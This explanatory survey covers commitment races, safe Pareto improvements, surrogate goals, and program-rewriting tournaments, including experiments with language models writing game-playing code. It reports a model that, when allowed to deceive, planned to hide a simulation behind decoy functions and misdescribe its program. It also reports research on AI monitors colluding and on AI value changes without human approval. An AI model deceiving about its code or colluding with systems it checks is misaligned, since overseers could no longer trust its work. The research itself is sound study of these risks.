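Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies but have slightly different ideas of what bullying is. Suppose they must divide 10 units of something, and agent 2 can use at most 5. One standard of fairness, the Nash bargaining solution, maximises the product of their gains and gives them 5 each. Another, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, so agent 1 gets 6.67 and agent 2 gets 3.33. If each agent has committed to the standard that favours it, they demand 11.67 units in total, and each considers the other a bully.

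Kokotajlo argues that even clever agents who see this coming have a reason to commit early, because they would all gain if everyone waited, but each would gain more by committing before the others. Blind commitment in Chicken has the same structure. But the race depends on uncertainty. If both players know the schedule on which switching costs rise, they can work out who will be committed first and avoid a crash.

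Another objection is that people rarely carry out devastating threats. Kokotajlo answers that a program can bind itself by altering its code, which people can't do, and that concern for reputation may restrain powerful agents less. People also do make brutal threats, particularly where no authority can stop them. These points make the danger plausible but don't show how likely it is, and Kokotajlo isn't certain it is a big problem.

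### Refusing to give in

A player can attack step 2 by refusing to reward commitments that rivals make to exploit it. In Chicken, it could dare against any rival that has committed to dare. The rival would then get −10 by committing and 3 by agreeing to swerve, so a rival that knows this doesn't commit.

The refusal has no effect on rivals that have already committed, or that will commit whatever they learn. Let r be the share of such rivals, and suppose the rest commit only against players that give in. A player that always gives in gets 1 against everyone. A player that refuses averages

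3(1 − r) − 10r = 3 − 13r,

which is at least 1 if r is at most 2/13. This is the same threshold as for blind commitment, because refusing also risks a loss of 11 for a gain of 2.

The player can reduce this risk by refusing only some of the time. If it dares with probability 2/15 and otherwise swerves, a rival that commits averages 13/15 × 5 − 2/15 × 10 = 3, no more than it gets from an agreement. Refusing slightly more often than this deters rivals that adapt, and is worthwhile if fewer than about 57% of rivals have committed regardless.

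Either kind of refusal is itself a commitment that rivals have to believe, because a player that has just seen its rival commit would rather swerve. The player also needs a rule for telling exploitation from a fair demand. Kokotajlo's two AI systems end up at war because both refuse to give in to bullies.

### Commitments that give way

Perhaps a player could commit to dare unless it finds that its rival has committed as well. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that works to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, considers a similar idea in a research agenda from April 2026. In its example, two AI systems each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource, and each can verify the other's demand only after a delay. They could promise to withdraw their demands if these turn out to be incompatible. But each may expect the other to exploit such a promise by demanding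 more, and so make its own demand unconditional.

In Chicken, this gives player 1 three options, with these payoffs:

| Player 1's choice | Rival stays free | Rival commits conditionally | Rival commits unconditionally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay free | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Commit conditionally | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Commit unconditionally | 5 | 5 | −10 |

Here, two players with conditional commitments both withdraw them and agree to swerve. Committing conditionally is never worse than staying free and is sometimes better, so suppose neither player stays free. The remaining four payoffs are 3, 1, 5 and −10, as in the original game, so the players are again playing Chicken, with "commit conditionally" in place of "swerve" and "commit unconditionally" in place of "dare". In the symmetric equilibrium they still crash 2.4% of the time.

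### Deciding as if one had not looked

An ordinary player that sees a committed rival compares −10 for daring with 1 for swerving, and swerves. An updateless player instead follows the policy that looked best before it learned anything about this rival. If it originally thought that at most 2/13 of rivals would commit regardless, its best policy was to refuse to swerve, so it still dares even though its refusal has failed to deter this rival. Rivals that can predict this have no reason to commit against it.

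But the result now depends on the player's initial beliefs. After seeing the same commitment, a player that began with an estimate of 10% refuses to swerve, while one that began with 20% swerves.

Two updateless players can also crash. Suppose each starts out 90% sure that the other will give way. Each then expects 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10 = 3.5 from committing to dare and 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 from staying free. Both commit and get −10. Neither swerves when it learns about the other, because each still uses its original beliefs, under which committing was best. An equally confident player would have gotten 5 against a rival that started out expecting stubbornness, so the advantage now depends on prior beliefs rather than on who commits first.

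Kokotajlo argues that agents have strong incentives to become updateless as soon as possible, and compares doing so to making many commitments at once. The Center on Long-Term Risk likewise treats a resolution to decide in this way as a commitment. An agent with limited computing power can't work out everything that follows from its beliefs, so it must decide how long to think before it fixes its policy. It may choose a foolish policy if it stops early, but if it keeps thinking, it may work out what its rivals will do and start adapting to them.

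### When the order of commitments matters

Some games leave nothing to race for. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, study commitments that nobody can revoke and that can depend on the other players' commitments, as smart contracts on a blockchain can. The players commit one after another and then play the game. Landis and Schwartzbach call a game Stackelberg resilient if its subgame perfect equilibrium payoffs stay the same whatever the order of the commitments. (Economists call a game with a leader and followers a Stackelberg game.)

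One simple game fails this test. Player 2 has a coin and can give it to player 1, who can then trigger a nuclear war that destroys both. Without commitments, player 2 keeps the coin because player 1 wouldn't carry out a threat of war. If player 1 can first commit to triggering the war unless it gets the coin, player 2 hands it over. But if player 2 first commits to keeping the coin whatever player 1 does, the threat is useless, so player 1 doesn't make it.

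In two-player games where the players take turns and see every move, the first to commit can roughly force any outcome if it can threaten the other player with a worse one. It can even threaten to punish the other player for making a commitment. British prime ministers write secret letters that tell submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. An order to retaliate could deter an enemy that knew about it. Landis and Schwartzbach imagine an enemy that has already ordered its submarines to strike if the letter calls for retaliation. Ordering retaliation would then bring about the attack it was meant to prevent, while not ordering it would leave Britain vulnerable.

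Chicken isn't resilient, because whoever commits first gets 5. The Prisoner's Dilemma isn't resilient either, but there commitment helps both players, because the first player can commit to cooperate only if the other commits to cooperate too. If commitments have to specify definite moves, both players get 3 whoever commits first. A game is certain to be resilient if all the players prefer the same outcome and that outcome is already the equilibrium.

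Two games with the same purpose can differ in their resilience to commitments. Landis and Schwartzbach compare two escrow schemes, which hold a buyer's payment until a sale is complete. One is resilient, but in the other the seller can use a commitment to force the buyer to dispute the delivery of an item that did arrive, and the buyer loses a deposit.

Checking whether a game is resilient is computationally hard in general, although a fast method exists for two players who take turns and see every move. Landis and Schwartzbach also prove that if a game is resilient when a given number of players can commit, it stays resilient when fewer can. A designer who has shown that a game is resilient when everyone can commit therefore doesn't need to check smaller groups.

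### Changes that leave nobody worse off

In games that aren't resilient, the players could try to agree on an outcome before anyone commits. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that this can fail in Chicken if each player expects to dare while the other swerves, because neither will then accept a payoff of 3 or a coin toss over who gets 5. A player might also pretend to have this expectation to get a better deal.

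A safe Pareto improvement changes how the players will play so that each does at least as well as they would have under their original way of playing, whatever that was. The players therefore don't have to argue about who would have won. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea with an example in which two countries both want an oil-rich desert. Each country leaves the decision to a representative, who can demand the desert or refrain. By default, both countries raise armies, and if both representatives demand the desert, the countries go to war.

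The countries could instead agree to send no armies but tell their representatives to treat a clash of demands as if it were a war:

| Representatives' choices | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs the representatives use without armies | The countries' true payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only country 1 demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only country 2 demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
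| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same payoffs with and without armies, so they should make the same choices. If they would have gone to war, each country gets 1 instead of −3; otherwise, nothing changes. Neither country needs to know which would have happened.

For example, in the symmetric equilibrium each representative demands the desert a quarter of the time. Each country's average payoff is then 0.75 with armies and 1 without them. But the agreement is just as safe if country 1 would always have demanded the desert and country 2 never would have.

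The false payoff for a clash is essential because, if the representatives used the true payoffs, demanding would always be better than refraining. Both would demand, and each country would get 1. A country that would have got 2 with armies would then be worse off under the agreement. Each country's instructions must also depend on the other's, because a country with an army gets 5 against an unarmed country, which gets −5.

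Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the rival does, so removing such options doesn't affect how they play. They also assume that the representatives play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the moves and the scale of the payoffs. The second assumption would fail if, say, a representative took more risks because it knew a clash would be harmless.

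Sauerberg and Oesterheld show how players can sometimes get a similar result without giving anyone false payoffs. They use Chicken with a payoff of −9 for a crash, and add a move for player 2, called concede, that gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing when player 1 dares or swerves. Player 2 would never choose it, because swerving always pays more. But the players can agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on paper and then let the two notes determine their real moves and a payment between them:

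- If only player 1 writes "dare", player 2 concedes and player 1 pays it 3. The payoffs are 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. If only player 2 writes "dare", the payoffs are the other way round.
- If both write "swerve", player 2 concedes and player 1 pays it 4, so both get 4 instead of 3.
- If both write "dare", they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve. Each averages −2 instead of −9.

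Every payoff moves halfway towards 5, so the players have the same incentive to write "dare" as they had to dare. If players can pay outsiders and be paid by them depending on the result, such improvements exist in almost every game where the players' total payoff can vary.

### Surrogate goals

A player can sometimes achieve a similar effect by changing its goals. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named them in a 2017 blog post.

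Suppose a rival threatens to destroy something worth 10 to an agent unless the agent hands over 2. The agent gives in 80% of the time, and the rival carries out the threat the rest of the time. The agent loses 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6 on average. Now the agent builds a successor that still cares about the original target but cares slightly more about a worthless object. The rival threatens the object instead. If the successor still gives in 80% of the time, the rival gets as much as before, but the agent loses only 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 on average by its original goal.

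The successor has to give in to threats against the new object as often as it would to threats against the old target. The rival would go back to the old threat if the successor gave in less often, and could extract more if it gave in more often. Carrying out the new threat must also leave the rival no worse off than carrying out the old one, or the rival may not switch.

### Open problems

Safe Pareto improvements reduce the harm from incompatible commitments, but players still have to choose them. In its agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk asks when each player would do so. A player may worry that a rival will demand more once conflict is less harmful. Two conditions could reassure it. Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demands whether or not its rival takes part in the improvement. Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the same demands it would have made if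 it had known beforehand that its rival wouldn't take part.

An agent can satisfy the first condition and violate the second. For example, it might demand 60% from every rival because it expects most of them to take part, but it would have demanded only 50% if it had known that this particular rival wouldn't. Researchers at the center haven't settled whether the second condition is necessary.

If it is, an agent probably has to adopt a surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitment. An agent that already has a surrogate goal will be careful about its demands because it cares about what the rival will threaten, while one that sets its demands first, knowing that a surrogate goal will protect it later, has less reason for restraint. This adds time pressure, since an agent that commits to its demands too early may lose the chance to make conflict less harmful.

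DiGiovanni and colleagues' result that players lose nothing by including a renegotiation routine leaves several questions open:

- It assumes that players commit without influencing each other. Unpublished work at the center suggests that the main argument survives without this assumption, but an agent that announces its commitment first might change the others' incentives.
- Its assumption that rivals won't punish players for the routine could fail if rivals set their demands by a crude test, such as whether a player uses these improvements at all.
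- Each player must be able to verify how the other's program would have responded to different programs. With a surrogate goal, it might be enough to verify that the goal has changed.

Players may also prefer different improvements, which recreates the bargaining problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution, in which a player accepts only improvements that give its rival no more than a complete concession would. This guarantees that nobody ends up worse off than if they had fully conceded to the others' demands.

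Oesterheld has raised a more basic doubt. Players should prefer an improvement on the default to the default itself, but they may have reason to prefer some other strategy to both. A country that can reconsider its instructions, for example, might demand more instead of making war harmless.

Rules against self-modification could also stop an AI system from adopting a surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines developers who forbid a system to change its values without human approval, and a conflict that leaves nobody to approve the change. The center suggests an exception for such cases. It also plans to test whether current AI models recommend commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, and *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how to start.

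## Rewriting programs against a population of opponents

A program that will meet many different opponents has to do well against them on average, so the best program depends on how common each kind of opponent is. If the opponents can also rewrite their programs, the mix may have changed by the time the new program plays.

### When tit-for-tat pays

Suppose a share x of the opponents play tit-for-tat and the rest always defect. Each match lasts ten rounds, everyone knows this, and there is no discounting. A player's total from one match is:

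| | Against tit-for-tat | Against constant defection |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 30 | 9 |
| **Always defect** | 14 | 10 |

Tit-for-tat gets 0 in the first round against a defector and 1 in each of the other nine. The two programs therefore average

tit-for-tat: 30x + 9(1 − x) = 9 + 21x

always defect: 14x + 10(1 − x) = 10 + 4x.

Tit-for-tat is at least as good when 17x ≥ 1, or x ≥ 1/17. In a population of 100 opponents, six tit-for-tat players are enough. The threshold is low because tit-for-tat loses only 1 point by cooperating first with a defector but gains 16 against another tit-for-tat player. With n rounds per match, the threshold is 1/(2n − 3), so longer matches lower it.

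Now suppose every player revises its program after each set of matches, writing the best reply to the programs it has just met. If they were all playing tit-for-tat, the best reply is to play tit-for-tat for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, when the opponent can no longer respond. Every player makes this change, so in the next set of matches they all defect in round ten. The best reply to that is to defect from round nine.

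| What everyone plays | Payoff to each | Best reply | Payoff the reviser expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | Defect in round 10 | 32 |
| Tit-for-tat, then defect in round 10 | 28 | Defect from round 9 | 30 |
| Tit-for-tat, then defect from round 9 | 26 | Defect from round 8 | 28 |
| … | … | … | … |
| Cooperate once, then defect | 12 | Always defect | 14 |
| Always defect | 10 | Always defect | 10 |

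Each revision would gain a player 2 points if nobody else made it, but everyone makes it, so they all lose 2. After ten revisions, everyone defects throughout. Backward induction gives the same result, but here nobody has to reason more than one step ahead.

A single player can't reverse the slide into defection by switching to tit-for-tat, because tit-for-tat scores 9 against a defector and defection scores 10. At least 1/17 of its opponents would also have to switch to tit-for-tat.

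### Growth without decisions

A population can also change without anyone choosing a better program. In replicator dynamics, a standard model in evolutionary game theory, a program's share of the population grows if it earns more than the population's average and shrinks if it earns less. With only tit-for-tat and constant defection present, the share x of tit-for-tat changes at the rate

x × (tit-for-tat's payoff − average payoff) = x(1 − x)(17x − 1).

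This is negative below 1/17 and positive above it, so which program takes over now depends on whether tit-for-tat's initial share is above that threshold. Suppose each program's share of the next generation equals its share of all the points scored. Tit-for-tat then passes half the population after 13 generations if it starts at 10%, but dies out if it starts at 5%.

Replicator dynamics can only change the shares of programs already present. A population that starts with these two programs and more than 1/17 tit-for-tat ends up cooperating and stays that way, because the program that defects in round ten never appears. Players who revise deliberately would write that program as soon as it scored better. They can also change all at once and try to forecast what others will write next.

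### Tournaments with an unknown field

Tournaments show how much a strategy's success depends on the other entrants. The post *A new preprint* (2025) describes a project to re-create Axelrod's second tournament. It reports that tit-for-tat did not win when the researchers entered every strategy in a library of more than 250. The best of Axelrod's original entrants came sixteenth. Researchers had trained almost all of the top fifteen by reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for scoring well.

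In 2013, the discussion site LessWrong held a tournament in which programs could read each other's code. *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (Mennen, 2013) lists 21 entries, and each played every other entry once. The top three ignored their rivals' code and chose at random, and the winner was biased towards defecting.

Luck played a large part in this. Three entries that behaved identically scored 24, 28 and 26. When a reader ran the tournament another 100 times, the official winner came third on average:

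| Entrant | Official score | Average over 100 reruns | What the program did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | 33 | 37.08 | Cooperated with the three simple cooperators and defected against everyone else |
| selbram | 34 | 36.15 | Checked the rival's code but in practice always defected |
| Margaret Sy | 39 | 34.95 | Chose at random, usually defecting |

Defection scored well because many of the programs that cooperated would also have cooperated with a program that simply defected. Quinn's program also waited nine seconds before defecting, so that a rival that ran it twice would exceed the ten-second time limit and score nothing.

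The entrants had to guess what the others would submit, and the most ambitious ones guessed badly. The person who wrote selbram's program had expected many more entries that simulated their rivals and copied the result. One commenter concluded that people who worked hard on their programs had prepared for others who had done the same, and so neglected the simple programs that made up much of the field. The commenter argued that programs that detect random players and defect against them would do much better in a second tournament. Another reader expected the next winner to be a program designed to beat those. Knowing the previous entries helps an entrant only if the others don't also revise their programs in response to them.

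### A clique and its traitors

The Darwin Game adds population growth to a tournament. In each turn of a match, two programs each name a number from 0 to 5. If the numbers add up to 5 or less, each program scores its own number; otherwise both score nothing. Two programs can cooperate by alternating 2 and 3, so that each averages 2.5 points per turn. A program's share of all the points then determines its share of the next generation, as in replicator dynamics.

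In a college class that played the game in 2001, several students formed a clique. Their programs recognised each other by opening with 2, 0 and 2, and were then supposed to cooperate with each other and play 3 against everyone else. Three members' programs sent the signal but cooperated with outsiders too. After one generation, these programs had grown from 100 copies each to about 130, while the loyal members' programs had about 98 each and later died out.

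An opening sequence is easy to fake, so when LessWrong readers played the game in 2020, a new clique agreed on a shared program, CloneBot, that checked whether its opponent had the same code. Like CliqueBot, CloneBot would cooperate with its copies, but only until generation 90, after which each member's own secret code would take over.

The check could identify a clone but couldn't force a member to submit one. In *The Darwin Game* (2020), a member called Multicore entered a different program, EarlyBirdMimicBot, which took the lead between generations 21 and 40 and eventually made up the entire population. The clones died out before generation 90, so their secret code never ran. In an unofficial run, also described there, the same program took the lead at the clones' expense.

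CloneBot was less strict than CliqueBot, which defects against any program whose code differs from its own. CloneBot's early strategy gave attackers less than they would have got by cooperating, but a program with different code could still do well against it by cooperating. A program that betrayed the clique therefore lost much less than one that deviates from CliqueBot does.

Multicore also had secret allies, whose programs played 2 against EarlyBirdMimicBot so that it could take 3 every turn. EarlyBirdMimicBot recognised these programs by simulating them. Simulating rivals was risky because one of them, MeasureBot, contained code meant to harm any program that simulated it. Multicore had feared something like this and restricted simulation so tightly that EarlyBirdMimicBot ended up simulating only its allies.

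Because groups of programs grew, early success mattered more than later skill. The rules made copies of the same program cooperate perfectly from the first turn, while different programs might waste several turns settling which one should play 3. Once only cooperators remained, the largest group scored the most because it met its own copies most often.

One reader suggested that a program could have won by rewriting its own file. The rules banned storing information between generations and editing rivals' files, but they apparently allowed this. The program could have exploited the simple entries for 10 or 20 generations and then replaced itself with a proper CloneBot, but only if the game reloaded each program's file between generations.

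### Language models that rewrite their programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner studied repeated revision directly. They first tested whether language models could understand strategic code, using 239 human-written programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. Kimi-K2, the model that later wrote the programs, was right 86.7% of the time when it reasoned step by step, and still 83% of the time after they replaced the names in the code with meaningless ones. Across models, programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

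In the main experiment, two copies of Kimi-K2 wrote the programs, and each run had ten rewriting rounds. Before each match, each model described its new strategy in words and then turned it into code. It had seen the rival's previous program and the earlier results, but not the rival's new program. Its own program could read that new program during the match.

Each model received one of three instructions. The first was to maximise its score. The second was to do so as cooperatively as possible, without deceiving or harming the opponent, while defending itself if necessary. The third allowed deception and stated that the opponent would later see the model's code. The researchers ran each pairing of instructions ten times in two games, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a coin game similar to the one used to test LOLA. In the coin game, a player gains 1 point for taking any coin, and taking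 one of the opponent's colour also reduces the opponent's score by 2.

The researchers measured code-reading by tracing how each program used its rival's text. In both games, the drop mentioned earlier came right after the first rewriting round, the only one in which the models had no previous program to study. But the models kept responding to their rivals. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, compared each later program with the rival's previous one and classed only 9.9% as unrelated.

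The drawback of this shift is that a program written to counter the rival's last version can be out of date by the time it plays, because the rival has been rewritten as well. The players in the ten-round example had the same problem because each prepared for opponents who had just changed. A program can avoid this problem by reading the rival's current code during the match.

The instructions affected what the models wrote. Cooperative models mostly defended themselves against the rival's previous program and sometimes copied parts of it. Models allowed to deceive tried to exploit their rivals most often, and only they wrote misleading programs with any regularity. Models told only to maximise their score mixed attack and defence.

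In one coin game, a model that was allowed to deceive noticed that its rival followed a fixed rule for moving towards a coin. The model planned a program that would simulate the rival's reply to each possible move and choose the best move. It also planned to hide the simulation behind harmless-looking names and a decoy function, and to describe the program as a slightly improved version of a simple rule. The rival would read this program before writing its next one, so the code could also influence what the rival wrote.

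Deception brought little benefit overall, as the deceptive models did not do much better than their opponents. All three kinds of model generally did best against cooperative opponents, which the deceptive and score-maximising models exploited only moderately. In the coin game, the score-maximising models were strongest, while results in the Prisoner's Dilemma varied with the pairing.

Programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma also became simpler as the models settled on variants of tit-for-tat. The models knew how long each match would last, so they could have written programs that defected in the last round, then in the last two, and so on. They may have favoured tit-for-tat partly because their training data contained so much about it. In the coin game, where they had fewer well-known strategies to draw on, their programs grew more complex until the last rewriting round.

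Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs from each pairing to model a population. They started with equal shares of the three kinds of model and applied replicator dynamics. In the coin game, the models that maximised their score took over from every starting mix. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the cooperative and deceptive models each formed a stable state, so the outcome depended on the starting mix, as it does with tit-for-tat and constant defection.

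The shares in this model belong to instructions, each of which produces a series of different programs, so selection acts on ways of revising programs. But the language models wrote programs for only one opponent at a time, so the experiment doesn't show what they would write for a mix of opponents. It also used a single base model from 2025. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest adding more players to see whether two might cooperate against a third.

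A smaller experiment addressed the problem of stray spaces. Two copies of another model, DeepSeek-V3, separately wrote programs meant to cooperate with similar programs, without agreeing on any text beforehand. Over ten 20-round matches, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated 305 times out of 306. Programs can therefore cooperate based on similarity even when their wording differs, at least when the same model writes both with the same instructions.

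### Replying to one program or to many

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* turns this kind of revision into a systematic search. While the opponent's program stays fixed, a language model writes a program in reply, then improves it using the resulting payoffs and tests of whether the code runs. The method worked in several coordination games and in a game where players have to gather food together. Players' interests largely agree in such games, so there is little danger that each improvement will provoke a hostile reply.

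In rock-paper-scissors, as in matching pennies, replying to the latest program leads round in circles. Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, avoid this by keeping every earlier program in a pool. Their method repeats four steps:

1. Play all the programs in the pool against each other.
2. Calculate an equilibrium of the game in which players choose among those programs, possibly at random.
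3. Have a language model write a program that does well against that equilibrium mixture.
4. Add the new program to the pool.

If the pool contains only a program that plays rock, the model should write one that plays paper. With both in the pool, the equilibrium is to always play paper, so the next program should play scissors. Once all three are in the pool, the equilibrium gives each a probability of 1/3, and no new program can gain against it on average.

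Hennes and colleagues tested the method on matches of 1,000 throws, where a program can also look for patterns in its opponent's moves. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the programs and then played the final mixtures against 43 programs that people had written, most of them for earlier competitions. One version tried again up to ten times if a new program lost to the current mixture. Another used AlphaEvolve, a system that mutates many programs in parallel and keeps the best. The table gives net scores per match:

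| Method | Average score | Worst loss to any one opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, with up to ten retries | 159.8 | 37.7 |
| Code, with AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 |
| Neural networks trained against a similar pool | −108.9 | 423.2 |
| A language model that predicts each move directly | 193.2 | 67.2 |

AlphaEvolve produced the programs that were hardest to exploit, but they gained the least from weak opponents. Hennes and colleagues explain that weak programs gradually drop out of the equilibrium mixture, so the search stops rewarding programs that exploit them. A player that knows it will meet many weak opponents, as in the 2013 tournament, would want a different balance between exploiting others and being hard to exploit. The tests covered only games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, so the programs had no reason to cooperate.

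Sakana AI's *Digital Red Queen* uses a similar pool for Core War, a 1984 game in which programs fight inside a simulated computer. Code and data share memory, so programs can modify themselves during a battle. As a language model evolved new programs against a growing number of earlier ones, the programs became more robust.

### How much programs need to see

Tit-for-tat needs a minimum share of fellow reciprocators because it loses a point in the first round against every defector. A program that reads its rival's code can avoid that loss. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, CliqueBot does as well against a defector as another defector would, so it outperforms constant defection if it has any copies of itself to meet. The minimum share therefore drops from 1/17 to zero.

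Duclaux and colleagues studied a population of eight programs that know which program they face. The payoffs were 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating against a defector. The population included DupocBot, which defects unless it can prove that its rival will cooperate, and some programs from the 2013 tournament. When the programs' starting shares were random, every simulated population ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection was also an equilibrium.

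Most of these populations ended up as mixtures of DupocBot, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot, which all cooperate with each other. CooperateBot always cooperates, and TitForTatBot cooperates if its rival would cooperate with CooperateBot. Both can be exploited: a constant defector gets 3 from CooperateBot, and a program called OBot gets TitForTatBot to cooperate by cooperating with CooperateBot, but defects against TitForTatBot itself. DupocBot defects against both the constant defector and OBot.

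Cooperation therefore needs enough copies of DupocBot. Let a, b and c be the shares of CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DupocBot, which each earn 2:

- A constant defector gets 3a, so it doesn't gain if a ≤ 2/3.
- OBot gets 2a + 3b, so it doesn't gain if c ≥ (1 − a)/3.

Together these conditions require c to be at least 1/9. Duclaux and colleagues found the same minimum in every fully cooperative equilibrium of their eight programs. Replicator dynamics do not keep c at or above this minimum, because the three programs earn the same while no exploiter is present.

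Duclaux and colleagues then gave each program only the probabilities of facing each possible rival. A program cooperated if the rivals it would cooperate with had a high enough combined probability. They call this threshold the program's caution. They measured transparency from 0, where the program has no information about its rival, to 1, where the rival is fully identified. They were concerned that AI systems meant to check each other's work might collude, which in this model means cooperating.

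Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency rose. With caution at 0.8 and signals based on rivals' behavior, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. With caution at 0.5, a transparency of 0.14 was enough, or 0.07 if the signals reflected code similarity. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency.

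Below the threshold, populations usually ended in mutual defection, but in a few narrow ranges they cycled. The outcomes of two pairings depend on an unsolved question about proof length, so the results also rely on an assumption about those outcomes. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but no single threshold separated cooperation from defection.
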